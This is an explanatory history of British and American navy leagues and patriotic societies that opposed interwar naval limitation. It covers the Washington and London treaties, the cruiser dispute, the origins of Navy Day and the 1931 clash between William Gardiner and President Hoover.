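# Navy leagues and the campaign against naval disarmament between the world wars

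## What were the navy leagues, and what were they fighting?

Navy leagues were civilian societies that campaigned for larger fleets. The first appeared in Britain in 1895, and by 1902 Germany and the United States had their own. After the First World War, the chief naval powers agreed a series of treaties that set ceilings on the number, size or armament of their warships. The British and American leagues faced limits that their founders had not planned for. Patriotic associations, shipbuilders and naval officers in Britain, the United States and Japan faced them too. People at the time usually called this "disarmament", but "naval limitation" is more accurate because a fleet could grow and still stay under its ceiling.

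### Why governments wanted limits

When the war ended, the three largest navies were all set to expand. Congress had approved the biggest building programme in American history, the Japanese Diet (the parliament) voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers, and Britain was building the huge battle cruiser *Hood*. The historian Richard Fanning (1994), in *Peace And Disarmament*, describes the navy as the largest single expense in both the American and Japanese national budgets. Japanese naval spending rose from $85 million in 1917 to $245 million in 1921. The United States could have afforded a naval race, but Japan could not, and Fanning doubts that Britain could after the cost of the war. The savings also appealed to people who might have been expected to want more ships, such as Charles M. Schwab of Bethlehem Steel, who approved of the American policy of limitation.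 Most businessmen hoped that the policy would lower their taxes.

Weariness with war mattered most in the United States. In the 1920 election, voters turned against President Woodrow Wilson's agenda, which included a plan for more than fifty first-line ships, according to a U.S. Navy history. His successor, Warren Harding, resisted calls for a conference until support for disarmament peaked and both houses of Congress passed a resolution asking for one. Public pressure was weaker elsewhere. Fanning finds no strong public desire for disarmament in Britain, where the government had its own reasons to negotiate, including the approaching expiry of its alliance with Japan. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, calculated that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their own, more threatening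 fleet.

Many people also believed that arms races cause wars, and their main example was the naval race between Britain and Germany. From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet to challenge Britain's, Britain outbuilt it, and in 1914 the two countries went to war. Calvin Coolidge, US president from 1923, was one of many in his generation who blamed the war on the arms race. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), argues instead that Britain had won the race well before 1914 and that the race did not cause the decision for war, though it left a distrust that narrowed the room for diplomacy. He adds that foreign observers, especially Americans, tended to think the race had led directly to the war. The peace settlement of 1919 gave the belief some legal standing, because the covenant of the League of Nations stated that peace required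 countries to reduce their armaments to the lowest level consistent with national safety.

### The four conferences

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, opened the Washington conference of 1921–22 by proposing that the powers stop building capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers, and scrap existing ships that he named. The treaty of February 1922 kept most of his plan. Its text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), allows 525,000 tons of capital ships each to the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 to Japan, and 175,000 each to France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. With a few listed exceptions, none of the five powers could lay down a new capital ship for ten years.

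The United States, Britain and Japan also agreed to leave the fortifications and naval bases on many of their Pacific islands as they stood. Japan had demanded this in exchange for accepting the lower ratio. American naval officers, most of whom opposed the treaties, objected that the fleet could no longer defend the Philippines. Fanning thinks the officers were right, and that Harding and Hughes probably knew the public would never have paid for that defence.

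Coolidge called the 1927 Geneva conference to extend limits to the smaller warships, whose total tonnage the Washington treaty had not capped. France and Italy declined to take part. The British, American and Japanese delegations met from 20 June to 4 August but could not agree about cruisers, and they left without a treaty. Relations between Britain and the United States then sank to what Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, calls a nadir.

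**London, 1930.** The same three powers succeeded here, partly because the Depression had made economy urgent and partly because their political leaders now staked their own reputations on a result. The text, transcribed in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the holiday in capital ships to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy, and set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Together the two treaties produced these ceilings, in tons:

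| Class of ship | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60% |
| Cruisers with guns over 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Cruisers with smaller guns (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
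| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Across the four classes limited in 1930, Japan received 69.75 per cent of the American figure, just under the 70 per cent its naval staff had demanded. In the larger cruisers, which admirals on both sides of the Pacific thought decisive, it received 60 per cent. The treaty softened this by delaying American construction. The United States agreed not to complete the last of its eighteen large cruisers until 1938, so Japan, with twelve, would have about 72 per cent of the American figure in 1935 and a falling percentage after that.

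At the London conference of 1935–36, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", which meant the same permitted naval strength as the United States and Britain. Both refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed that March set no limits on total fleet size (New Zealand government, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1936). It limited the size and guns of individual ships and required signatories to give four months' notice before laying a keel. Its fourteen-inch limit on battleship guns would rise to sixteen if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937, and Japan did not.

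### Why cruisers became the quarrel

A cruiser was a fast, lightly armoured ship that could scout for a battle fleet, escort convoys or hunt merchant shipping. The Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but did not limit how many a country could build. With battleship construction suspended, navies turned to cruisers and built them to these limits. Such ships became known as treaty cruisers. Japan began four 10,000-ton ships in 1923, and the British naval staff recommended seventeen that year. The General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised the US Secretary of the Navy on building programmes, asked for sixteen.

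The three navies wanted cruisers for different purposes, which made a common ratio much harder to find than it had been for battleships. American planners expected to cross the Pacific with few bases on the way in any war with Japan. The General Board therefore wanted a cruiser that could steam 10,000 miles, reach thirty-five knots and carry eight-inch guns, and it concluded that such a ship needed the full 10,000 tons. The British had to guard their empire's trade routes. By 1927 the Cabinet and the Admiralty had settled on keeping seventy cruisers, and wanted a limit on their size to hold down the cost. Japanese war plans relied on wearing down the American fleet during its long approach, and the harder-line admirals held that this required 70 per cent of American strength.

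So "parity" between Britain and the United States had no agreed meaning. If the two navies had equal tonnage and the Americans used theirs for large ships, the British would have either too few ships for their trade routes or many small ones that the American ships outgunned. If both built small ships, the American fleet would be poorly suited to the only war the Americans were seriously planning. This dispute wrecked the Geneva talks. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the conferences, Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed it as one over "silly little cruisers".

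The 1930 treaty got round the difficulty by allowing the United States more large cruisers and Britain more small ones. The Americans could also give up any of their last three large cruisers, of about 10,000 tons each, and build 15,166 tons of small ones in its place. If they had traded all three, their cruiser total would have been almost exactly 339,000 tons, the same as Britain's.

### The peace organizations

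Fanning credits organized peace groups with doing much to bring about the Washington conference. They were strongest in the United States, where two stand out. The National Council for Prevention of War began in 1921 as the National Council for the Limitation of Armaments. Frederick Libby, a Quaker, ran it from Washington as a clearing house for churches, women's organizations, and farm and labour groups. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, whose president was the Chicago social reformer Jane Addams, went further. A women's conference under Addams at The Hague in December 1922 called for universal disarmament by land, sea and air, and saw "no practicable half-way measure". Both organizations wanted more than the governments were offering, and the American government kept its distance. Harding appointed an advisory committee to represent public opinion at the Washington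 conference but left most peace-group members off it. Hughes found the committee useful mainly for deflecting criticism.

The League of Nations Union, the largest of the British peace societies, was more cautious. It promoted arbitration, disarmament by international agreement and the League of Nations, and it attracted members of Parliament such as Lord Robert Cecil. Historians call this outlook pacificist. Unlike pacifists, who reject force in all cases, pacificists work to abolish war but accept force in some. Fanning judges that the union never became politically powerful, partly because it refused to cooperate with other peace organizations and got on badly with some Labour politicians, including the future prime minister Ramsay MacDonald.

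Japan's peace movement was young and close to the state. The League of Nations Association of Japan urged action on the Washington treaties in 1922 and had good access to ministers, but it depended on business donations and government subsidies, including 100,000 yen from the Foreign Ministry in 1924–25. This left it little independence if official policy changed.

### The navy leagues before 1914

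The British Navy League grew out of a newspaper scare about the state of the fleet. Spenser Wilkinson, military correspondent of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, had spread the alarm and helped organize the society's first formal meeting on 10 January 1895. He soon fell out with the other members over whether they should pass judgement on the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, and the disagreement outlasted his involvement. *The Imperial Maritime League* (Fleming, 2016) describes a minority in senior positions who saw the society as an unofficial overseer of naval policy and were ready to use politics to get their way. Most members preferred to educate the public and stay on good terms with the admirals.

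Its published aims favoured the majority. The society would teach people how far Britain depended on imports, persuade them to regard naval spending as a form of insurance, and keep the navy above party politics. It reached 14,000 members by 1901, mostly in port towns and public schools. From 1896 it organized the annual celebration of Trafalgar Day, the anniversary of Nelson's victory in 1805, and it helped train boys for a life at sea. At the 1895 general election and later ones, it also sent candidates "test questions" designed to extract a promise to press for adequate naval spending.

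The German Navy League, founded on 30 April 1898, fits the description of a civilian society less well. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz initiated it through the Imperial Naval Office, which he headed, to put popular pressure on the German parliament to pay for his fleet. Public enthusiasm for the navy was nonetheless real and widespread among the educated middle class, and Fleming notes that German patriotic societies far outgrew their British counterparts.

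The founders of the US Navy League were mostly old navy men. Some had served in the Civil War, resigned when promotion stagnated afterwards, and returned for the war with Spain in 1898. They set up the league in 1902, arguing that war could reach the United States only by sea, so a strong fleet was the cheapest insurance of peace. Theodore Roosevelt, the first president to endorse the league, gave it part of his Nobel Peace Prize money. Its members, like those of the British society, saw themselves as working for peace, and they still said so when they opposed the peace movement in the 1920s.

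By 1907 the old disagreement in the British Navy League had become a split. Admiral Sir John Fisher was reorganizing the Royal Navy, concentrating ships in the North Sea and, his critics suspected, saving money for a Liberal government. Two members, Harold Wyatt and Lionel Horton-Smith, wanted the league to attack him publicly. When the executive committee refused, they broke away and in January 1908 launched the Imperial Maritime League. The *Navy League Journal* called its founders a "group of malcontents". The new league attracted Rudyard Kipling, Arthur Conan Doyle and several newspaper editors, but it lacked a branch network to match the Navy League's and never gained a mass membership.

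The Imperial Maritime League had its main effect on the British Navy League, the society it had left. Fleming shows that the older society overhauled its organization, declared itself willing to challenge the government and the Admiralty, and gained members as a result. For example, the Imperial Maritime League campaigned against the Liberal government's Naval Prize Bill while the British Navy League at first stayed silent. The House of Lords rejected the bill, and the British Navy League became more hostile to it. The larger, more respectable society had moved toward the position of the small, intransigent one, and it then took over most of its role.

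It is harder to say how much all this contributed to the naval race. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* credits the British Navy League with considerable influence during the crisis over naval spending in 1909 and the general election of January 1910. Fleming is more sceptical of pressure groups in general, arguing that they rarely swayed ministers directly but could shape how people discussed an issue. Bönker's account for 1914-1918-online also suggests that the leagues had limited direct influence, since it traces the German programme to Tirpitz and the Kaiser, and the British response to a government determined to stay ahead. The leagues helped to turn fleet reviews and ship launches into national spectacles, which fed hostility between the two countries even after Britain had won the race. They seem to have made the race more popular and harder to stop, but it would probably have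 happened without them.

### The position in 1919

Victory removed the British Navy League's best argument, the threat from the German fleet. German crews scuttled most of their interned fleet at Scapa Flow in June 1919, and the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to a small navy with no ship above 10,000 tons. This also left the German Navy League without a battle fleet to campaign for. The two strongest foreign navies now belonged to the United States, Britain's partner in the war, and Japan, Britain's ally since 1902. The British Cabinet judged a European war unlikely for the next five to ten years, which gave the Treasury a strong case for cutting naval spending. In its report for 1919, the British Navy League admitted to "some difficulty" in framing a policy, citing the disappearance of the German fleet, the birth of the League of Nations and the attitude of the United States. It resolved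 to avoid anything "controversial or political", but its members soon rebelled against this position.

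## How did the US Navy League campaign, and why did Hoover attack it?

The US Navy League grew quickly during the debate over military preparedness in 1915 and 1916, but by the end of the war it was on bad terms with the navy. In July 1917 an explosion killed several people at the Mare Island navy yard in California. A month later the league issued a statement suggesting that labour interests were blocking the investigation. Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, called this a slander and demanded the resignation of the league's president, Robert M. Thompson, who offered to resign if Daniels did too. Daniels then barred the league's representatives from ships and naval stations and refused the clothing that its volunteers were knitting for sailors.

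Peace hurt the league more than Daniels had. Membership fell, and the league's magazine, *Sea Power*, ceased publication in 1921 (Winkler 2022, *Langley Participated in First Navy Day*). So the league had no journal of its own in the year Hughes proposed scrapping much of the American building programme. The resulting treaty was also very popular, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 1.

The league made no serious attempt to defeat the treaty. It accepted the 5:5:3 ratio and asked Congress for a fleet that matched it. Captain Dudley Knox, who ran the navy's historical office, put the officers' case much more harshly in *The Eclipse of American Sea Power* (1922). Knox argued that the United States had given up a lead that its 1916 building programme was about to secure, by scrapping new ships while other countries scrapped mostly old ones. He also thought a ratio in capital ships was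 a poor measure of sea power because it left out merchant shipping and overseas bases. Britain was far ahead in both, and the promise not to fortify the Pacific islands meant the Americans could not catch up in bases there.

Knox was asking his readers to regret a treaty that most Americans liked. The league's position was easier to promote because it could present itself as the treaty's defender. Its main argument for the next decade was that equality with Britain was settled national policy, and that anyone who let the fleet fall below equality was failing to carry that policy out. The weakness of this argument was that the treaties set ceilings but did not oblige any country to build up to them.

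### Why the navy needed an outside voice

Many officers believed they had lost the public argument over the Washington conference, and they had few means of making their case. The navy's first peacetime press office, which Daniels had created in April 1917, closed in September 1921. For several months afterwards, one junior reserve lieutenant handled public relations for the whole Navy Department. *Sea Power Goes Celluloid* (Wadle, 2017) describes how Edwin Denby, Daniels's successor, set up a new Information Section just before the conference ended. It had fewer than six staff, none of them trained in the work. When nine destroyers ran aground off Point Honda, California, in September 1923, killing 23 men, the office took more than a week to tell the public what had happened.

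The navy's publicity had problems besides money. Officers called the navy the "silent service" and tended to look down on publicity, and Congress disliked seeing government agencies promote themselves. An officer who campaigned openly for more ships was also opposing the budget of the president he served. Wadle's earlier thesis, *The Fourth Dimension of Naval Tactics*, concludes that the navy relied on outside groups such as the US Navy League to lobby the public for expansion because it had so little ability to do so itself.

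Later in the decade the navy found a second outlet in Hollywood. From January 1929 a Motion Picture Board reviewed the scripts of studios that wanted to film aboard navy ships, and it could demand changes or refuse to cooperate. It handled about 60 requests in ten years. MGM's *Hell Divers* (1931), shot partly on the carrier *Saratoga*, was a box office hit. The navy insisted on a black bar across the screen to hide the gear that stopped landing aircraft.

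Wadle thinks this work did a good deal for the navy's image. The historian Rob Schorman, who reviewed Wadle's book in *#Reviewing Selling Sea Power* (The Strategy Bridge, 2019), is less convinced that the publicity office mattered. He points out that many of the episodes in the book do not involve the office, and that the navy could not get the studios to promote preparedness in the late 1930s. The league still had a role under either view, because films could make the navy exciting but were no use for explaining to a congressman why the country needed 73,000 more tons of light cruisers.

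### Who began Navy Day?

The league's best-known activity was Navy Day, which it first held on 27 October 1922, Theodore Roosevelt's birthday. Most popular accounts credit the league with the idea. *Navy Day Will Be Observed Oct 28*, a newspaper notice from a later year, says the league inaugurated the day in 1922. *A Navy Day to Remember* (2022), by theleansubmariner, reprints the *New York Tribune*'s preview of the celebrations and also gives the league the leading role.

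The archives suggest that the idea came from inside the Navy Department. According to Wadle, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., persuaded the league to "sponsor" the day. His evidence includes a document of 6 July 1922 in Roosevelt's papers and a memorandum to Roosevelt from Rear Admiral William Pratt, dated 15 July and titled "Notes on a Naval Day and Naval Clubs". Both predate the letter that Captain Luke McNamee, the head of naval intelligence, wrote on 28 July to William Howard Gardiner, a civilian writer on naval affairs who was active in the league. Winkler, drawing on Wadle's book, agrees that navy leaders orchestrated the celebration through the league.

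This account seems better because it rests on letters written at the time and explains why the public version was different. The day would have looked like self-promotion if the navy had announced it. The league may have suggested the date, as a note in the *Davis Collection* says, but Roosevelt's son could easily have thought of his father's birthday himself.

The first Navy Day was a modest success. About 1,500 people visited the *Langley*, the navy's first aircraft carrier, and President Harding sent Denby a letter of support. Although Harding had called the Washington conference, his argument was close to the league's. He wrote that a programme of "lessening naval armaments" gave the country all the more reason to keep the navy efficient.

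Navy leaders had planned Navy Day as a single event, but the league decided to repeat it. Winkler reports that in 1923 the league collected endorsements from 35 governors, and that 50 of the largest cities held observances, 30 radio stations broadcast speeches, and hundreds of newspapers covered the day. About two-thirds of those papers praised the navy in their editorials, including some that had questioned the need for a Navy Day a year earlier.

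These figures are impressive for a society that had been close to collapse, but they are weak evidence of support for more ships, since a governor could sign a proclamation honouring sailors without committing himself to any building programme. Navy Day did give the league a fixed date each year and a reason to write to every newspaper in the country. It also gave naval officers a respectable occasion to speak in public, which became important in 1931.

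### Tables, letters and ready-made speeches

The league spent the rest of the year supplying statistics. The Harvard Crimson's *October 27 set aside for national* (1923) gives its reasoning: the navy needed a majority of Congress, not just a friendly congressman, so the league had to give the navy's friends information they could spread. Its officers were well connected. The vice-presidents and directors in 1923 included John W. Weeks, then Secretary of War, as well as Thompson and Gardiner.

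The league typically made its case with tables showing how many tons the American fleet was below the treaty limit in each class of ship, beside the same figure for Britain or Japan. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, reports that when President Herbert Hoover signed the London treaty in July 1930, the American fleet was 153,698 tons below its permitted maximum and the Japanese fleet only 5,728 tons below. The league put this contrast into letters to the public, newspaper editors and members of Congress.

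The Navy League campaigned for a programme that the General Board had drawn up. The board had chosen to believe that the London treaty required the United States to build to its limits. In October 1930 it sent the Secretary of the Navy, Charles Francis Adams, three plans: one for the coming fiscal year, one to reach treaty strength by 1936, and one running to 1947. Adams thought the last two too expensive and approved only the first. Burton French, who chaired the House subcommittee on naval appropriations, denied that the treaty's limits were mandates to build and described them as bounds "beyond which no nation may go".

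French was right about the treaty, but the General Board also made the practical argument that American negotiators at the next conference would bargain better with real ships than with permission to build them. The board could make such arguments in testimony to congressional committees, but unlike the league, it could not write to the editor of every congressman's local paper.

The league was a small operation. *Time* reported in November 1931 that its members contributed $30,000 a year, well below the income of the largest peace organizations. Its connections partly made up for this. Ogden Mills Reid, publisher of the *New York Herald Tribune*, sat on its executive committee, as did the paper's editorial writer Henry Cabot Lodge, grandson of the late senator of the same name. Fanning notes that Lodge wrote in favour of a navy built to treaty limits, and that the National Council for Prevention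 of War took him seriously enough to commission a rebuttal.

### Gardiner and Hoover

By 1931 Gardiner was president of the league. He had trained as a chemist, made money in electrical engineering and retired early. He had never served in the navy, but he spent so much time with admirals, and knew their work so well, that his friends called him "the Admiral". He had been attacking Hoover since before the London conference, accusing him of "starving" the navy and of "congenital pacifism".

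The league's official line on the London treaty was milder than its president's, recommending that the Senate ratify the treaty with amendments and reservations. Fanning suggests that many big-navy supporters could accept the treaty because they assumed no further limits would follow. They expected the government to build what the treaty allowed, and the league proposed a $767 million programme.

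Hoover, however, regarded the treaty as a way to spend less, because the Depression was shrinking the government's revenue and he wanted a balanced budget. He was also preparing for the World Disarmament Conference, which would open at Geneva in February 1932, and had agreed to an Italian proposal for a one-year truce in naval building from November 1931. That autumn he and Adams began cutting the navy's estimates for the following year. The administration also announced that it would build only five of eleven destroyers that Congress had funded.

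Relations between the league and the Navy Department had meanwhile cooled. Pratt, who had written the memorandum on a "Naval Day" in 1922, became chief of naval operations in September 1930. He was one of the few senior officers who supported the London treaty, and on Hoover's instructions he ordered officers not to criticize the administration's policies in public.

The quarrel began with Navy Day. The league had written sample speeches for admirals to deliver around the country, and the Navy Department had agreed to distribute them. Time describes the speeches as full of contentious material about ratios, tonnage and building plans. One speech reached the White House by chance. Hoover lost his temper and told Adams to stop the speeches and keep officers to uncontroversial subjects.

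This helps explain why Hoover, in the middle of a banking crisis, attacked a society that raised $30,000 a year. He suspected that naval officers were using the league to campaign against his policies, and the speeches gave him good reason to think so. The General Board's arguments had gone to the league, and serving admirals were about to repeat them on a national holiday that the navy had devised. Other recent events had also primed him to see a conspiracy. Two years earlier, Americans had learned that shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against agreement at the Geneva conference of 1927.

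Hoover's Navy Day message, on 27 October, warned against "extremists" on both sides: those who would weaken the public's will to support necessary forces, and those who would waste public money. The next day Gardiner released a fourteen-page pamphlet, *The President and the Navy*, accusing Hoover of trying "at every turn to restrict, to reduce and to starve" the fleet. He made specific charges about the London negotiations and the building programme. He also attacked Hoover's earlier suggestion that navies should let food ships pass unharmed in wartime, a pointed insult to a man who had made his name feeding Belgium during the First World War. Gardiner held that blockades shortened wars, so the proposal would lead to "bigger and bloodier" ones, and that it showed the president's "abysmal ignorance" of what navies were for.

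Hoover answered on 29 October. His statement, in Hoover's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1976), denounced an "indirect campaign of misinformation" against his efforts to cut spending and avoid higher taxes. He had already judged Gardiner's claims false when he said he would appoint a committee, including members of the league, to which government agencies would demonstrate Gardiner's "untruths and distortions of fact". He would then expect a public correction and an apology.

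To choose the members, the White House asked the league for its membership list. The league's executive secretary declined to hand it over until his superiors approved. Hoover told reporters the next day that he was still waiting, and on 2 November he named five men:

- John Hays Hammond, a mining engineer, who became chairman
- Admiral Hugh Rodman, retired
- Eliot Wadsworth, a former Assistant Secretary of the Treasury
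- William R. Castle, the Under Secretary of State
- Ernest Lee Jahncke, the Assistant Secretary of the Navy

Hammond, Wadsworth and Jahncke belonged to the league, but Time regarded all three as administration men. Gardiner said he stood by his statement and would welcome an impartial investigation. He added that he was surprised that a president would investigate a matter that touched on his own policy, since investigation was Congress's job.

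The league's executive committee then met and backed Gardiner by seven votes to one, according to a Time report the following week. Most of its members were Republicans, which made it awkward to vote against a Republican president. The one dissenter, Henry Breckinridge, a Democrat and former Assistant Secretary of War, objected to Gardiner's "unseemly and unjustified language". Hoover's committee held its first meeting the same day, at the Metropolitan Club in Washington.

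In 1931 Adams disputed figures from the World Peace Foundation of Boston, which showed that the United States spent $553 million a year on its navy and Britain $243 million. He called the comparison misleading and put the true figures at $375 million and $350 million, with the British figure excluding naval aviation. Adams and the foundation were evidently each choosing the statistics that suited them. The following day he condemned the Navy League's methods.

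### Which of Gardiner's charges were true?

Hoover's committee worked for about two days and took no testimony. It compared the pamphlet with government records, paragraph by paragraph, and on 6 November it unanimously found "many inaccuracies, false assertions and erroneous conclusions". The procedure was unfair to Gardiner, who had no chance to answer, but the committee was right on most points of fact.

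| Gardiner's charge | The committee's answer | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington treaty set a 10:6 ratio between the whole American and Japanese fleets | The ratio covered only capital ships and aircraft carriers | Wrong |
| The London treaty's ratios were already in effect | The limits applied from 31 December 1936 | Wrong in law |
| Hoover held up five cruisers in 1929 and other powers did not respond in kind | He delayed three, and Britain suspended two cruisers and cancelled three other vessels | Wrong |
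| Hoover and the British prime minister "admittedly" made agreements that they never fully disclosed | There were no secret agreements | Unsupported |
| The Senate Foreign Relations Committee could not see the full record, even in closed session | Any senator could read it in confidence | Partly right |
| The building truce would stop work on 87,600 tons of ships | It would not affect ships already under construction | Wrong |
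| Hoover had failed to build the fleet up after the London treaty | The United States had more treaty tonnage under construction than any other power | Largely right |

The error about the truce was the most serious because other figures depended on it. Gardiner claimed that the truce would give Britain and Japan an average gain of 17.5 per cent over the United States in the smaller classes of warship. He had wrongly assumed that work would stop on everything then being built, including seven cruisers of 10,000 tons each. Those cruisers made up about 70,000 of the 87,600 tons in his calculation, so removing them eliminated most of the supposed gain. The committee also found that Gardiner, whose League claimed to specialize in "accurate information", had printed tables he knew to be out of date without labelling them as such.

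The committee called Gardiner's charge about the Senate's access to the record "without foundation", which was too strong. Hoover had offered to let individual senators read the papers if they kept the contents confidential, and some did. But in 1930 Time reported that Henry Stimson, the Secretary of State, was withholding the documents from the Foreign Relations Committee on Hoover's orders, on the ground that publication might embarrass foreign governments. A senator who accepted Hoover's terms could not use what he had read in the debate.

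Hoover had told the committee to examine assertions of fact and leave aside Gardiner's opinions and general naval policy. The committee followed this instruction when it suited the president. For example, it declined to consider the argument about food ships because that was a matter of opinion. Yet it ruled that Gardiner's view of Hoover's attitude to the navy, which was also a matter of opinion, was "wholly unwarranted".

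The US Navy was clearly below treaty strength. In July 1930 it was 153,698 tons short, about 13 per cent of the total tonnage the two treaties allowed the United States, while Japan was less than 1 per cent short of its own total. If both countries had built to their limits, Japan would have had about 64 per cent of the American tonnage, but on these figures it had roughly 73 per cent. On paper, slow American building had given Japan more than the 70 per cent its negotiators had sought at London.

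The committee replied mainly by listing the ships under construction: seven cruisers, an aircraft carrier, three submarines and five destroyers, at a cost of about $175 million. It was right that no other power was building more treaty tonnage, but the United States was also furthest below its ceiling and so had the most left to build. Subtracting the 87,600 tons under construction from the 1930 shortfall leaves about 66,000 tons not yet started. This is a rough estimate, since some ships had entered service in the meantime and others had become too old to count. The committee was also right that the London limits did not apply until the end of 1936. But the treaty expired on the same day, and large warships took years to build, so a government that wanted treaty strength by then had to start soon.

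Other evidence supports the complaint that Hoover was underfunding the fleet. Price finds that many ships went to sea with 70 per cent of their normal crews, Adams stretched the interval between overhauls from a year to eighteen months, and in October 1930 Pratt took 48 ships off the active list to save nearly $11 million. When Pratt retired in 1933, *Time* wrote in its *ARMY & NAVY* column that Hoover had almost halted the building programme.

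Gardiner's broad claim was therefore sounder than most of the details he used to support it. Hoover had decided against building to treaty strength. That decision had a reasonable defence, since the treaty permitted it, the government was short of money, and new American ships might have wrecked the coming conference. But the inquiry's terms excluded naval policy, and the public argument was mostly about whether Gardiner had told the truth. A pamphlet limited to the tonnage figures and the list of postponed destroyers would have been much harder for Hoover to answer.

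### The effect on the league

Gardiner had still not apologized, but most of the press sided with the president. The Kansas editor William Allen White wrote that the whole country was applauding Hoover. In London, The Spectator's *Mr. Hoover's Critics* (1931) called the charges "exploded in every detail", though it pointed out that Hoover had been forced to publicize how many warships he was building just as he prepared to ask other countries for restraint.

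According to Fanning, Hoover also forbade naval officers to belong to the league, and federal investigators looked into its affairs. They found that it was small and had no branch offices outside Washington. The chapters that had organized Navy Day in the early 1920s must have lapsed or been little more than groups of local volunteers. Membership fell sharply after the committee reported, and Gardiner had to resign.

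The pamphlet does not seem to have protected any of the navy's funding. The department had first asked for $401 million for the next fiscal year. Time reported that November that Hoover's final figure was $343 million, $17 million less than the navy was spending that year. The officers who shared Gardiner's views kept their posts, and the General Board went on recommending a fleet built to treaty strength. The league also kept Navy Day, which remained an official occasion until 1949, when the Secretary of Defense merged it into Armed Forces Day.

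## How did American patriotic societies and veterans oppose the peace movement?

The US Navy League could supply statistics and friendly editorials, but it had few members. The American Legion and the Daughters of the American Revolution (DAR) had local branches across the country. Veterans of the world war founded the Legion in 1919, and it had about 600,000 paid-up members in 1925, judging by an appeal in The American Legion Weekly (1925) for 400,000 more to make a million. The DAR, a society for women descended from those who had fought for independence, dated from the 1890s. *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s* (LoCasto and Sklar, 1998) describes how the DAR mostly put up monuments and held commemorations until the war, when it bought war bonds, knitted for sailors and enjoyed the recognition.

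Naval building was a side issue for both the Legion and the DAR. At its 1923 convention, for example, the Legion passed 91 resolutions on the care of disabled veterans alone. But the two organizations could reach voters in towns where few people had heard of the General Board. When they did campaign on defence, they spent much of their effort accusing the peace movement's leaders of serving Moscow.

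### What they wanted for the navy

At the American Legion's first convention, in 1919, a committee called for a "relatively small regular Army and Navy" that could expand quickly in an emergency, according to the Legion's own history. By 1923 the Legion wanted more ships. *To Aid All Ex-Service Men*, a newspaper summary of that year's convention, lists a resolution to bring the navy's auxiliary ships up to the 5:5:3 standard for capital ships. The delegates also endorsed the American Peace Award, a competition for peace plans, and told their commander to appoint a permanent committee on international peace. Legion officials were also promoting an international conference on air forces. Their adjutant, Lemuel Bolles, wanted to find out whether other countries would accept limits and, if not, to start strengthening American air power immediately.

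The Legion would accept limits that other countries shared, but it wanted the United States to build in the meantime. This brought it into conflict with Hoover in July 1929, after he postponed three cruisers during talks with Britain. Work on them had been due to start that autumn. In the official statement, which Stimson sent by telegram, the government acknowledged that Britain was well ahead in cruisers but said it would not start the three ships until it had considered how they would affect an agreement on parity. The Legion's national commander, Paul McNutt, criticized the decision, according to *Naval Reduction*, a newspaper report from that August.

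In his reply, the *Letter to the National Commander of the American Legion* (1929), Hoover began by welcoming McNutt's assurance that the Legion supported parity with Britain. He argued that it was better to seek parity by agreement than by "rival construction programs", which had so far produced "disparity, not parity", and that the problem was far more intricate than McNutt's "simple formula". Both men wanted parity but disagreed about whether to keep building during the talks. Hoover had an obvious reason to describe the Legion as an ally, so his letter is better evidence that they agreed on the goal than that the Legion was enthusiastic about the coming conference.

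The DAR also supported naval limitation at first. It lent the government its Memorial Continental Hall for the Washington conference. Its president general, Anne Rogers Minor, told members that the conference aimed only to limit armaments to what defence required, and that peace did not "lie in the direction of pacifism". Women and Social Movements' *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations of the 1920s* reprints her message. The DAR and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) both celebrated the resulting treaty, according to the editors' note to *Helen C. Travis to Jane Addams* (Travis, 1924). Peace groups saw it as a first step toward disarmament, while the DAR saw it as a chance to build the fleet up to the treaty's limits.

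By 1924 some chapters of the Daughters of the American Revolution had hardened their terms. Eight from the Chicago area wrote to Jane Addams that they opposed American disarmament "until such time as all class A nations will disarm" (Daughters of the American Revolution, 1924). They added that "insidious forces" inside the country made a strong defence necessary regardless of any threat of attack from abroad. Because a treaty could in principle meet the first condition but could not deal with enemies at home, their position came closer than the Legion's to ruling out any agreement.

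The DAR's national leaders did not go that far. Flora Walker, who chaired its National Defense Committee, shared Knox's complaint about the scrapping of new American ships in 1922, but she based her case on the Washington treaty. In *New Ships for Old, Uncle Sam's Need*, a newspaper summary of one of her articles, she argues that Americans needed replacements for their old ships and were "entitled to them" under the treaty. In 1928 Walker declared the DAR's support for a large building bill backed by Curtis Wilbur, the Secretary of the Navy. She justified this by saying that the society had already endorsed the Washington ratio. But the ratio did not apply to cruisers, so endorsing it had not committed members to any particular number of them.

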